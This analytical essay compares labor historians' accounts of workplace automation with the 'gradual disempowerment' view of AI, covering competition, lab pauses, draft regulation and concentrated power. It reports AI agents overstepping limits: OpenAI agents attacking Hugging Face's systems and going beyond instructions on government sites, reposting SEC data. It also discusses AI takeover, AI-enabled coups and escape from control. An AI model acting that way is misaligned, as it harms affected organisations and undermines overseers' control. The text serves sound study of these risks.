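Many people use AI at work because they want to. He et al. cite a 2026 survey in which more than 70 percent of software developers said they used it daily, and their own early users had started before the order to double output. Nobody needed to force AI on these developers the way Lancashire's mill owners had forced the self-acting mule on their spinners. A developer may use AI to finish early, to avoid dull work, or to keep up with a colleague. The last reason is a small case of competitive selection, and a manager who compares developers' output strengthens it without giving any order about AI.

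Managers like some of the tools that supervise their staff. In the OECD survey, 60 percent said algorithmic management improved their decisions, and, unlike Amazon's warehouse managers, they felt it gave them more freedom to decide. But 28 percent also said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision went wrong, and 27 percent said they couldn't follow the software's reasoning. Managers who can't explain a decision fit poorly with the account in which management knows what it wants and gets it. They are also some of the best evidence for the drift account, because they have authority over a process they only partly understand. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), which reports the survey in full, records what managers perceived, so it can't show whether their decisions improved.

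Some employers push AI even where it seems to slow people down. For *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, Bansal (2026) interviewed Amazon office staff, including a software developer who said much of her job was now correcting mistakes made by the company's programming tool. She and many of her colleagues did not feel much faster. People can be mistaken about their own speed, and employees unhappy with a policy may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But if she is right, neither higher output now nor lower wages explains why the company wants her to use the tool.

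Executives may also be following fashion, or afraid of being the only company without AI when a rival makes it work. Or they may accept losses now because they expect the tools to improve and their staff to learn. This last reason has some support from He and colleagues, who found that the largest gains came only after about nine months of use, so a company that judged AI after one quarter would have underestimated it. But the same finding makes it easy to justify a long trial even when it is going badly. Air Force contractors kept their unreliable NC machines for years because somebody else was paying. A software company that raises its AI bill twentyfold is spending its own money, so its managers probably believe in the result, but they may not have measured it.

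Coinbase's firing of engineers who would not use AI is harder to explain by a desire for output alone. A manager who cared only about the code could judge engineers by it and let them write it however they liked. The managers may have expected these engineers to fall behind soon, or they may have wanted engineers who did as they were told, and we can't tell which from the dismissals alone.

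## Whether proof of human interests refutes drift

The histories describe many people who considered a machine and had reasons for wanting it. General Electric's headquarters asked in writing what it would mean to leave lathe operators in charge, and Amazon's planners explained why they wanted software to overrule warehouse managers. The main writers on drift don't deny that people make such decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect managers and officials to hand work to AI knowingly, one decision at a time, because their rivals are doing it. The histories should therefore refute only the view that machines reach workplaces without human decisions. To refute Kulveit and colleagues, a labor historian has to show that the people who decided had real freedom to decide otherwise, and that AI leaves people similar freedom.

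### Rival designs and the scale of the choice

The labor-process reply starts from the claim that firms had more than one workable design. Record-playback did slightly better than its brief use in America suggests. Noble's 1979 essay cites, in a footnote, Erik Christiansen's 1968 study of British workshops, which found six jig borers (machines for drilling very accurately placed holes) that used record-playback. Christiansen reported that machinists kept their old pay scale and control of the whole job only where shops used record-playback or plugboards, panels on which a worker sets the machine's steps by hand. So the method worked outside the laboratory, and it seems to have had the effect on the shop floor that American managers disliked.

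Six machines are very few, and a design that works can still be too expensive for a firm with competitors. Noble partly answers this by noting that NC was risky for such firms too. He writes that numerous companies went bankrupt because they believed salesmen's claims about it, though he names none. A better answer is that the simpler Japanese controls sold without military money.

A harder objection comes from Allan Dafoe's 2015 analysis of technological determinism, published four years before his paper with Zwetsloot. He observed that people mostly use the term to dismiss other people's views. He proposed using it instead for a family of claims that put more emphasis on technology's tendency to develop on its own course and to shape society.

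Autonomous drift requires a course that people don't control, whereas much of what critics call determinism is only the belief that machines have large effects. A writer can accept the second idea without the first. The tomato harvester reshaped California farming, but it didn't follow a course of its own, because researchers at a public university had decided to build it.

Dafoe also thought some of the disputes were about the meaning of "technology". If "numerical control" means the tape, the motors and the circuits, then it left open who would write the programs, as the operators at Kongsberg showed. If it also means the planning office and the locked controls, then it did bring its own way of organizing work, but only because the definition includes that organization.

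Dafoe's most damaging point for the labor-process reply is that determinists and their critics may both be right, depending on how large a piece of history they are looking at. Up close, Edwards and Pease argued over two designs, and the Air Force could have backed either. At a larger scale, the choice looks much smaller. The United States, Britain and Australia all automated their telephone exchanges, whether a regulated monopoly or the state ran them. Record-playback and numerical control meant very different things to a machinist in Schenectady, but either would have let a machine cut copies of a part without him. Showing that managers picked one over the other does not show that they could have decided against automation.

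Noble's defenders can answer that people live and work at the smaller scale. Whether an office or a machinist wrote the programs had little effect on the spread of automation, but it mattered a great deal to the machinist, perhaps for the rest of his career. This only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people will keep any part in running things. Still, the small choices may affect the large outcome. If most firms adopted AI in a form that let workers edit and refuse its decisions, as Kongsberg's operators could with their programs, people would at least be able to notice where things were going.

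### Control or profit

The reply then holds that firms chose the design they did because managers wanted power over workers. Noble knew the obvious objection, that managers want this power only because it pays, and called it reductionism. In his footnote about balance sheets, he added that, by the same accounting, it is hard to distinguish between a machine that stops workers from holding back output and a gun held by a company's union-busting agents.

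The sociologist Vivek Chibber takes the opposite view, although he considers Braverman's book one of the most important works of political economy since the war. In Chibber and Naschek's *Is AI Coming for Our Jobs?*, a podcast from February 2026, he says that control over workers is a means to profit and never the goal. If capitalists wanted control for its own sake, he argues, they would buy equipment that helped them monitor workers but did nothing for productivity, and he says they don't. He describes capitalists as prisoners of the market, as workers are, because each has to lower the unit cost of his goods or lose to a competitor who does.

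The test is less decisive than it sounds, because an employer who cared only about profit might still buy a device that does nothing but watch people. The device may make them work harder, or let the employer stop paying extra to keep them honest. Companies do spend money on monitoring that moves no goods, as when Amazon scored its warehouses for the risk of union organizing. Chibber could reasonably say that Amazon expects to save money this way, but then the same purchase is consistent with both views.

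Noble thought managers' wish for control showed most clearly where government money had relieved firms of the pressure to cut costs, and he found examples from long before numerical control. Jigs and fixtures had also let employers hire cheaper machine operators, but he judged that the equipment cost at least as much as the problem it solved. The state paid for that change too, through the Ordnance Department in the early nineteenth century and the army and navy in the First World War.

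Noble read this history as evidence that profit alone does not drive automation, but it fits Chibber's view nearly as well. Managers may generally like machines that free them from depending on skilled workers, but a firm that spends its own money can afford this preference only as far as competition allows. Subsidized firms would then buy a great deal of control, and other firms would buy it when it was profitable, which is roughly what happened with NC. Managers can therefore genuinely want control while the market determines how far they act on that wish.

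The argument about drift depends heavily on how tightly profit limits firms' pursuit of control. If firms had wide room to pursue it, then other managers, or a union with a say in the design, would have produced different machines. If they had little room, a new manager would soon make the same decisions as the old one, so competition between firms would be the real driver and naming the manager would explain very little. Chibber comes close to accepting this second possibility. He calls technological change inevitable within capitalism and wants the labor movement to concentrate on who gets the benefits, which depends on the bargaining power of each side. A labor historian who uses his view to correct Noble can therefore still argue about distribution, but gives up much of the case against drift.

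The two hosts don't quite agree with each other, either. In Chibber and Naschek's *How Work Got So Bad*, recorded two weeks later, Melissa Naschek says that a very few people have almost total discretion over when and how to introduce new technology. Chibber doesn't object, although a prisoner of the market can't have that much discretion. Each description may suit a different kind of company. Ford could afford to keep an expensive programming language for years, which a tool shop with ten employees could not have done.

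### Deliberate choices under competition

Dafoe's 2015 paper also proposed a mechanism, which he called military-economic adaptationism, that could make history look determined. Under this mechanism, economic and military competition keeps technology and society on a narrow range of paths. Firms and governments try many combinations of machines and ways of organizing people, for reasons that can include a wish for control. Some combinations make their users richer or better armed, and other firms and governments then copy them or lose markets and wars. Eventually, the surviving arrangements are mostly ones that helped somebody compete. Every step can still be a decision that a named person made on purpose.

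It is unclear how narrow the range is. The American and Soviet air forces were intense rivals, yet at the end of the 1950s they were still building fighters on different principles. General Foods retreated from a scheme that saved it money and stayed in business. Cases like these suggest that competition removes arrangements that are much worse than the alternatives but leaves people a fair amount of choice among the rest.

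People can make deliberate choices that lead to an outcome none of them wants. In this example, two firms sell similar services and employ people to review their AI systems' decisions. Each firm must choose whether to keep its reviewers. In each cell, the first number is the first firm's profit in millions of dollars, and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
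| First firm keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First firm drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps its reviewers, the first firm earns 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If the rival drops its reviewers, the first firm earns 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. The first firm earns 1 more by dropping its reviewers in either case, and the rival has the same payoffs. So both firms drop their reviewers and earn 2 each, though each would have earned 3 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

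A historian with access to both companies' archives would find all the evidence that the labor-process reply requires: a workable alternative, a memorandum comparing it with the option chosen, and an executive who approved the choice expecting to gain. These findings would be correct, but neither company's files alone would explain why both firms ended up poorer. The historian would have to examine the two companies' choices together.

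A labor historian's best answer, though, is that people also set the payoffs in the table. A firm earns 4 by dropping review only if its customers accept the change and the law lets it keep the money when an unreviewed decision hurts someone. Suppose the government fines any firm without reviewers 1.5. Dropping review then earns 2.5 instead of 4 against a rival that keeps it, and 0.5 instead of 2 against a rival that doesn't. Keeping the reviewers is now better in both cases, so no firm pays the fine. The Lancashire wage lists did something similar for pay. If lawmakers leave the payoffs unchanged because companies lobbied them, a historian can name those people too. This answer is sound but incomplete, because lawmakers with rivals in other countries may hesitate to act.

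Two firms that expect to compete for many years might keep their reviewers without a law. Suppose each keeps its reviewers for as long as the other does, and drops them for good if the other cheats. A firm that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every year after that, so cheating doesn't pay if the firm values each year's profit at least half as much as the previous year's. But each firm has to be able to see whether the other still has people reading the decisions, which is difficult from outside. Each must also expect to keep competing, and a company may not expect that if it thinks it can win the whole market next year.

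The 2 is the most important number in the table. Suppose both firms instead earned 3.5 without reviewers, because they saved on wages while their customers suffered from the mistakes. Neither firm would regret the result. They would have got the outcome they wanted at other people's expense, and it would be misleading to call that drift. Evidence that somebody chose is consistent with both situations. It would help more to know whether firms would accept a rule that bound all of them.

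Autonomous drift also requires that no person or group can readily change its direction. In the example, neither firm can do so alone, but the two together could do so in an afternoon if they trusted each other. A dozen companies in several countries would need much longer.

### Developers who ask for limits

The companies that build AI have recently given some evidence of what they would accept. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 of their employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." The signatories worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller laboratories, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A day later, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

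They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. Their reason, in the text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

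These people sound like the two firms that earn 2 and would rather earn 3. But they asked for the means to slow down if necessary, and signing such a request required little of them. It is also convenient for a company to believe that its competitors leave it no choice, and an operations director who bought scheduling software might say the same about buying it.

Amodei's essays are more informative because they separate what one company can do from what it can't. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed three measures. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access to the company that employees have. This was the only measure one company could take alone, and it does not in itself slow anything down. The second, common limits on the pace of AI, would need agreement among companies in democratic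 countries, with government support because some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties. The third would need the agreement of authoritarian governments as well. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

Amodei does not describe himself as helpless, though. He writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly for the competitive reason that he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop it first, but also because he wants the medical and economic benefits, a goal that competition doesn't force on him.

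Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked for limits. A leading company has an interest in a rule that stops others from catching up. It is harder to suspect Altman and Elon Musk, who runs another AI developer, of this motive. Karpf reports that both responded favorably, even though a rule that kept the companies in their current positions would have left them behind. Perhaps they hoped it would slow Anthropic more than them.

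Three weeks after the open letter, OpenAI announced its own slowdown, without any agreement. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, OpenAI gave two reasons for concern. Its AI agents had attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and there was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classed as critical. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources into safety.

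OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, in both training and evaluation, that began in late September and ended on October 1. OpenAI had found that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to pause again. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal use of its models with tools, which is a continuing expense.

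OpenAI stopped twice within three months and stayed in business. That is hard to reconcile with a strict competitive account, in which any company that slows down alone must lose. An executive at another laboratory who says that a pause is impossible now has to explain how OpenAI was able to stop.

But we can learn little from the pauses about a stop long enough to change the industry's direction. The September pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had recently stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. A company with more demand than it can serve loses time by pausing, but not many customers.

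Siddiqui also reports that Altman had raised the idea of a joint pause with rival laboratories, which would be hard to agree on. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since argued for shared rules because a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, and has said that its own pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI has an interest in making that harm look large. Figures on how many customers, researchers and investors it lost would be better evidence than its own account or its critics' doubts.

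Governments could change the companies' incentives, but they compete too. President Trump agreed with China's president in September to share information about AI dangers, and then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," because it was far ahead of China. Condon also reports that Trump considers the fears overblown. Military competition, which is half of Dafoe's mechanism, and Trump's own opinion are both reasons not to slow down, so we can't tell from the remark how a president who took the fears seriously would have acted.

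### Leverage that depends on being needed

The remaining claim in the labor-process reply is that employers use AI much as they used earlier machines. Researchers have found a fair amount of support for this at Amazon and other companies. But the histories also describe what kept employers from getting everything they wanted, and those limits may not apply to AI. Noble wrote in 1979 that social relations determine a production technology twice, first when people with power choose the design, and again when the relative strength of workers and managers on the shop floor decides how it works in practice.

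The machinists had power because production depended on them. Operators could turn down their feed dials because managers who locked the dials risked a pile of scrap. Chibber calls skill the main leverage of individual workers, since a person who is hard to replace is hard to fire. He also thinks new technology renews this leverage by creating complicated occupations while managers break earlier ones into simpler tasks. His example is software engineering, which began almost as a craft before managers broke it up too.

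This renewal works only if the new occupations need people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may end that need, and the histories include a small example of what would follow. Once dial equipment worked, AT&T's telephone operators had little to bargain with, though other employers still wanted the labor of younger women. No historian of work has been able to study a case in which employers in general stopped needing people. In that case, the check these historians describe, workers holding their own against a machine, might no longer exist.

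Chibber would answer that people have feared this for about 180 years and that unemployment has never shown a long-term tendency to rise. In his example of bank tellers, cash machines spread rapidly from the 1990s, but advertised teller jobs, as he recalls, rose by 10 or 15 percent because banks opened more branches and tellers moved from counting money to advising customers. Tellers could make that move because no machine of the time could do the advising.

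Chibber allowed that AI would be something new if it could do work that depends on judgment and on tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't put into words. In February 2026 he saw no real sign of that. By September, Amodei was writing that AI had an increasing part in building the next generation of AI, and in November he wrote that it was surpassing human abilities in one field after another. Amodei has a commercial interest in these claims, but progress of this kind removes the main reason to expect the tellers' experience to repeat, though it doesn't show that employers have already stopped needing people.

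People might keep other kinds of leverage even if employers needed less of their work. Companies still want data about how people do things, but Meta's employees found that this gave them limited power. A company needs the data only until its models have learned from it, and can often buy it elsewhere. The law protected Meta's European staff better, whether or not they could be replaced.

Votes are a more promising source of influence than data, because a citizen without a job has as many votes as anyone else. Retired people in democracies receive a lot from governments that don't need their labor. Kulveit and colleagues would point out that these governments still depend on the taxes and services of everyone who isn't retired. Nobody knows whether elections would continue to restrain a state that needed hardly any of its citizens. Still, pensioners are a reason to doubt that people lose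 political influence as soon as they stop being economically useful.

Somebody also has to maintain the machines. Lancashire's mill owners still needed skilled minders decades after Andrew Ure had promised they wouldn't. Predictions that production will soon stop needing people have a poor record. But maintenance gives leverage to the people who do it, and there may be few of them. A union of data-center electricians could win excellent terms for its members without helping anyone whose job the data center had replaced.

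For now, the engineers and researchers who build AI can act most like Noble's machinists. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. According to Siddiqui, resignations and public warnings from former researchers preceded OpenAI's discussion of a slowdown in September. These employees have influence because they would be hard to replace. But the systems they are building do more and more of their work, so they may have only a few years to use that influence.

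## Whether the danger is better described as concentrated power

In the labor-process reply, the danger is that owners and managers would use AI to gain too much power over everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues roughly agree about what may happen to most people, but they think owners and managers could lose power as well.

### Davidson's objection

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how people might use AI to seize power, asked how the few people who own AI systems could lose power if those systems did what they wanted. He first argued that if machines did all the work, nobody would earn wages, but the machines' owners would still collect the income from them.

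A hypothetical economy of a hundred people produces 100 units a year. Everyone shares 60 equally as wages, and ten owners also receive the other 40 as profits. The owners get 46 altogether and the other ninety people get 54. Once machines replace all the workers, the owners get 100 and the others get nothing, though all of the income still goes to people.

Davidson doubted that AI systems could take much of this money for themselves, even if the law let them earn wages. Companies could copy the systems so cheaply that competition would push AI wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. People with money would also keep deciding what sort of culture sold. If some of it harmed its audience, others would see the harm and avoid it.

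Davidson's political argument depends on how few people are involved. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Their AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose control, and they would have every reason to listen. They also deal with the same rivals year after year, so they can punish cheating, as the two firms that dropped their reviewers could have done. Davidson guessed that a world where everyone lost power to well-behaved AI was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with aims of its own. He called his notes very rough, the product of a couple of days, so the figure mostly reflects how strongly he held the opinion.

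Davidson's argument helps the labor-process reply, but it works only if engineers can make AI systems as obedient as machine tools. Historians of machine tools never had to consider this condition, because a lathe has no aims that could conflict with its owner's. The claim that owners will end up with the power therefore depends on an engineering problem that nobody has fully solved.

Davidson also conceded that competition could take power from most people without anyone setting out to seize it, while elites let it happen. California's smaller growers lost power this way, on a small scale, to the mechanical tomato harvester. Drift and concentration can both describe the same event, with drift as the way power moves and concentration as the result.

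### How the few might lose control too

Kulveit replied in the discussion below Davidson's notes that formal power may stop being real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer sets them or decides how to spend them. An owner might likewise receive income on paper from companies that AI systems run, but have little say in any of it.

Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI systems would obey. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and he expected both officials and citizens to fight that. If the systems served the state as an institution, the people in office might end up approving decisions they had no part in making. Davidson asked why those people wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals.

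Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up their remaining power because they knew the alternative. That history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss. But the French court also read Voltaire, and some aristocrats sincerely came to believe they should have less power. AI-written books and films might persuade people in a similar way. The commenter thought this less likely than it sounds, because there was only one Voltaire, whereas AI could cheaply make the case for human control about as entertaining as the case against it.

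The reply about rivalry is more troubling. One of the paper's authors imagined a bargain that a powerful person might accept with open eyes: a hundred years of wealth and power, after which his AI takes over and does as it pleases. Once some people accept, the rest come under pressure to do the same, because anyone who holds back may have no power left to protect. Rivals who want to cooperate must also agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously correct division. (The two-firm example avoided this difficulty by making the firms identical.)

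Davidson answered that nobody would need such a bargain if they could hand control to an AI that represented their interests. The author expected such AI to perform much worse than less trustworthy systems, so competitors would not use it even if engineers knew how to build it. Much of the disagreement is about the size of this performance gap. Davidson is probably right about the few dozen people at the top if such AI performs nearly as well as the alternative, but if it performs much worse, they face the same pressure as everyone else.

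Owners may also give up control because exercising it slows them down. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the idea that whoever owns an AI system controls it. He expects many owners to let their systems act alone to keep up with competitors.

Shareholders are evidence for both sides of this question. Most of them know very little about how their companies operate, yet they still get their dividends. Their ignorance does them little harm because courts enforce their claims and somebody inside the company understands what it is doing, but a company run by AI might have no one who does.

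Davidson thought people could deal with a gradual loss of control as it appeared, when they would understand it better and have powerful AI to help them. But it would be a mistake to count on this if workers lose their leverage first, because by the time the people at the top noticed that they were losing control too, those who had experienced the problem longest would have the least power to help. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a further assumption in such scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption. If it stopped, employers would still need people, and the history of earlier machines would be a better guide.

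### Domination and disenfranchisement

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes between a group of people who use AI to disempower everybody else and a world that AI has made so complex that people struggle to understand or shape it. He sets both aside to study AI systems that seize power themselves, but his definitions apply more widely.

He defines domination as illegitimate power over another person. A good basketball coach has power over the players without dominating them, because they consent and the coach uses it for their benefit. Disenfranchisement means humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilization. By this definition, a single human dictator could dominate the world without disenfranchising humanity, since a human would still be deciding.

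The labor-process reply warns of domination, whereas Kulveit and colleagues mainly warn of disenfranchisement. The difference might not matter to someone with no income and no vote, but it affects what people can do about their situation. They can bargain with a dictator, overthrow him or wait for him to die, and none of this works on a tangle of systems that no one understands.

### Three routes to concentrated power

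The least deliberate route to concentrated power begins when workers lose their economic value. The few who own or govern the AI then gain power over the rest, even if none of them planned it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this the "intelligence curse" in 2025, by analogy with the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals tend to serve their citizens badly.

A seizure of power needs a plan. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in 2025 under the name "AI-enabled coups." An ambitious general or president has always needed many other people to go along, some of whom might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues observe that if a government can control its AI systems, they don't build up rival centers of power or defy orders out of conviction. AI surveillance might also let the government stop a protest before it really got going. Davidson worries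 more about coups than about workers losing their value, because a coup would leave power in even fewer hands.

Owners can also gain power legally, through their control of workplaces and of the infrastructure other people depend on. Amazon's planners moved decisions away from warehouse managers, and the Air Force shut small shops out of some contracts by requiring APT. A company whose AI model runs thousands of other businesses would have similar power over them, because it would set the price and the terms of use.

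Labor historians have a great deal of evidence about owners' control. They have much less about workers losing their value, for which the nearest comparison is still the oil state, or about someone taking over a country with AI's help, which has not yet happened. An argument that AI will concentrate power because employers have always used machines to control workers therefore covers only part of the danger it describes.

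### A test of reversibility

Four questions help to distinguish concentrated power from drift in particular cases: who benefits from the arrangement, who could reverse it, how much they would lose by doing so, and whether they could still reverse it in ten years. If the people who benefit could also reverse it without unacceptable losses, they hold the power, and the case is one of concentration. If even they could not, the arrangement is drifting, no matter who started it. The last question is for cases that begin as concentration and turn into drift.

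Amazon benefits from its staffing software, assuming the projected savings are real. Its executives could withdraw the software at any time, and the warehouse managers who ignore its advice are already gradually reversing its adoption. Both are fairly easy while the warehouses still employ people who know how to plan a shift.

Suppose Amazon then gets the "hands-off-the-wheel" planning that one of its engineers described. In ten years, local managers could no longer ignore the software, because they would have no decisions left to make. Executives could still order a return to human planning, but they would have to train people to do it and fit them into a business built around the software. In the model of AT&T's exchanges, giving one task back to people in an otherwise automated company raised its cost by more than a third. Amazon could perhaps afford that, unless a rival with the same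 software could take its customers. The danger here is therefore concentrated power, which fewer people can reverse each year.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A dispute over a draft law raises the same questions about the state. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk before it could block a model. The risk had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people, caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, and the bill would have overridden some state laws.

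Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's text might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was, and that it read as if the company's business interests had won. The draft let AI companies pay the independent evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and it required no license. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price, which would be a form of competitive selection among evaluators.

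Anthropic described the draft as partial and early. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's published proposals would look like as law, and that the draft left out some things the company hoped to see passed. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains.

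Within days, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company should not have presented the text as something like a finished bill and that the text's override of state laws was too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He wanted federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum, and said the company would support mandatory testing and powers to delay or block dangerous models. He also defended its record of seeking the strictest rules that could realistically pass, which he said had angered both opponents of regulation and safety advocates.

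A company's draft of a law it would have to obey is good evidence of what the company would accept, but weaker evidence of why. The damage thresholds matched those in California's AI laws, so Anthropic had not invented them for its own convenience. Still, developers stood to benefit from a law that made their models hard to block. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei himself warned in November against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

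If the draft had become law, Congress could have changed it, and the main obstacle would have been the political effort. In ten years Congress would have the same legal power but perhaps less practical ability to use it. Officials who had relied on evaluators paid by the companies might not know when a model was dangerous. They might also need the models to run their own departments, and then blocking one would be like switching off the electricity. In October 2026, by contrast, a few days of public criticism made the company promise changes.

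### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A month later, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should give up some decisions altogether. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI far more intelligent than people. Mills also cited past remarks by Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that there would be many cases where they should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

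Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to keep their agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, but both run competing businesses. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately feared such talk would feed a public backlash against the whole industry.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the Axios article had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Axios stood by the article. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his answer did not address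 his earlier remarks. He also had a commercial interest in the matter. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Anthropic had gone public the week before, and that its shares dipped below their offering-day price on the day he replied.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is sensible, but the drift account is about how a long series of tasks could add up to governing. Amodei accepts this in at least one case, the task of writing software. The Straits Times reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September. Some of that work speeds up development of the next Claude, and Amodei wants limits on how far AI builds its own successors without human supervision.

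He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praised human control without building anything different. If he is right, these executives' beliefs about human control have little effect on their products, as someone who believes in drift would expect. A labor historian would notice that all of them profit from automating more work, and that each has a reason to seem the most devoted to human control while doing it.

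### Remedies that pull against each other

Which description is right matters for competition law. Breaking up a dominant AI company would reduce its owners' power, but it would also create more rivals, who would find it harder to agree on limits. With three companies, there are three pairs of rivals that must trust each other, and with twenty there are 190. Davidson thinks coordination is manageable partly because there are few leading companies, and when he tried to imagine a convincing case of gradual disempowerment, he assumed about twenty companies. An agreement among three companies would be easier to reach and police, but it would also help keep those three in charge.

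Bargaining rights work best against owners' control of the workplace. A contract returned programming to General Motors' toolmakers, and one could also guarantee warehouse managers or pickers a say in staffing software. But these rights, like other leverage at work, weaken when employers stop needing people. AI researchers may now have the most leverage of any workers. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that a small group of them are challenging executives at OpenAI and other companies, and that any deal with the government may also have to satisfy them. That restrains the executives, but it also gives a few very well-paid people a great deal of influence over everyone else's future.

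If wages disappear, people will need income from something else. Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. With $200,000 in shares earning 5 percent, a person would have $10,000 a year without the state having to decide on each payment. One of the paper's authors made a good objection to this kind of plan, which is that a worker who loses his savings can live on his wages, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Everyone would be in the pensioner's position, relying on the state to protect their property. Small shareholders would also have little say in what the companies did.

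Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is necessary for any human to stay in control, but it can't determine which human that is. A perfectly obedient AI soldier would help someone planning a coup, because it would never refuse to fire on a crowd. Developers could train such systems to refuse unlawful orders, but someone would then have to decide whose interpretation of the law they followed.

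Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI's ownership of assets, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and countries that adopt it alone may fall behind countries that don't. Mowshowitz adds that a person who can't judge a decision, and who could be fired for delaying it, will probably just approve it.

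They also suggest measuring the problem, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. This is cheaper than most of the alternatives and useful whether the danger is drift or concentrated power. Governments could also ask companies how often their staff overrule the systems and how long the business could run with the systems switched off.
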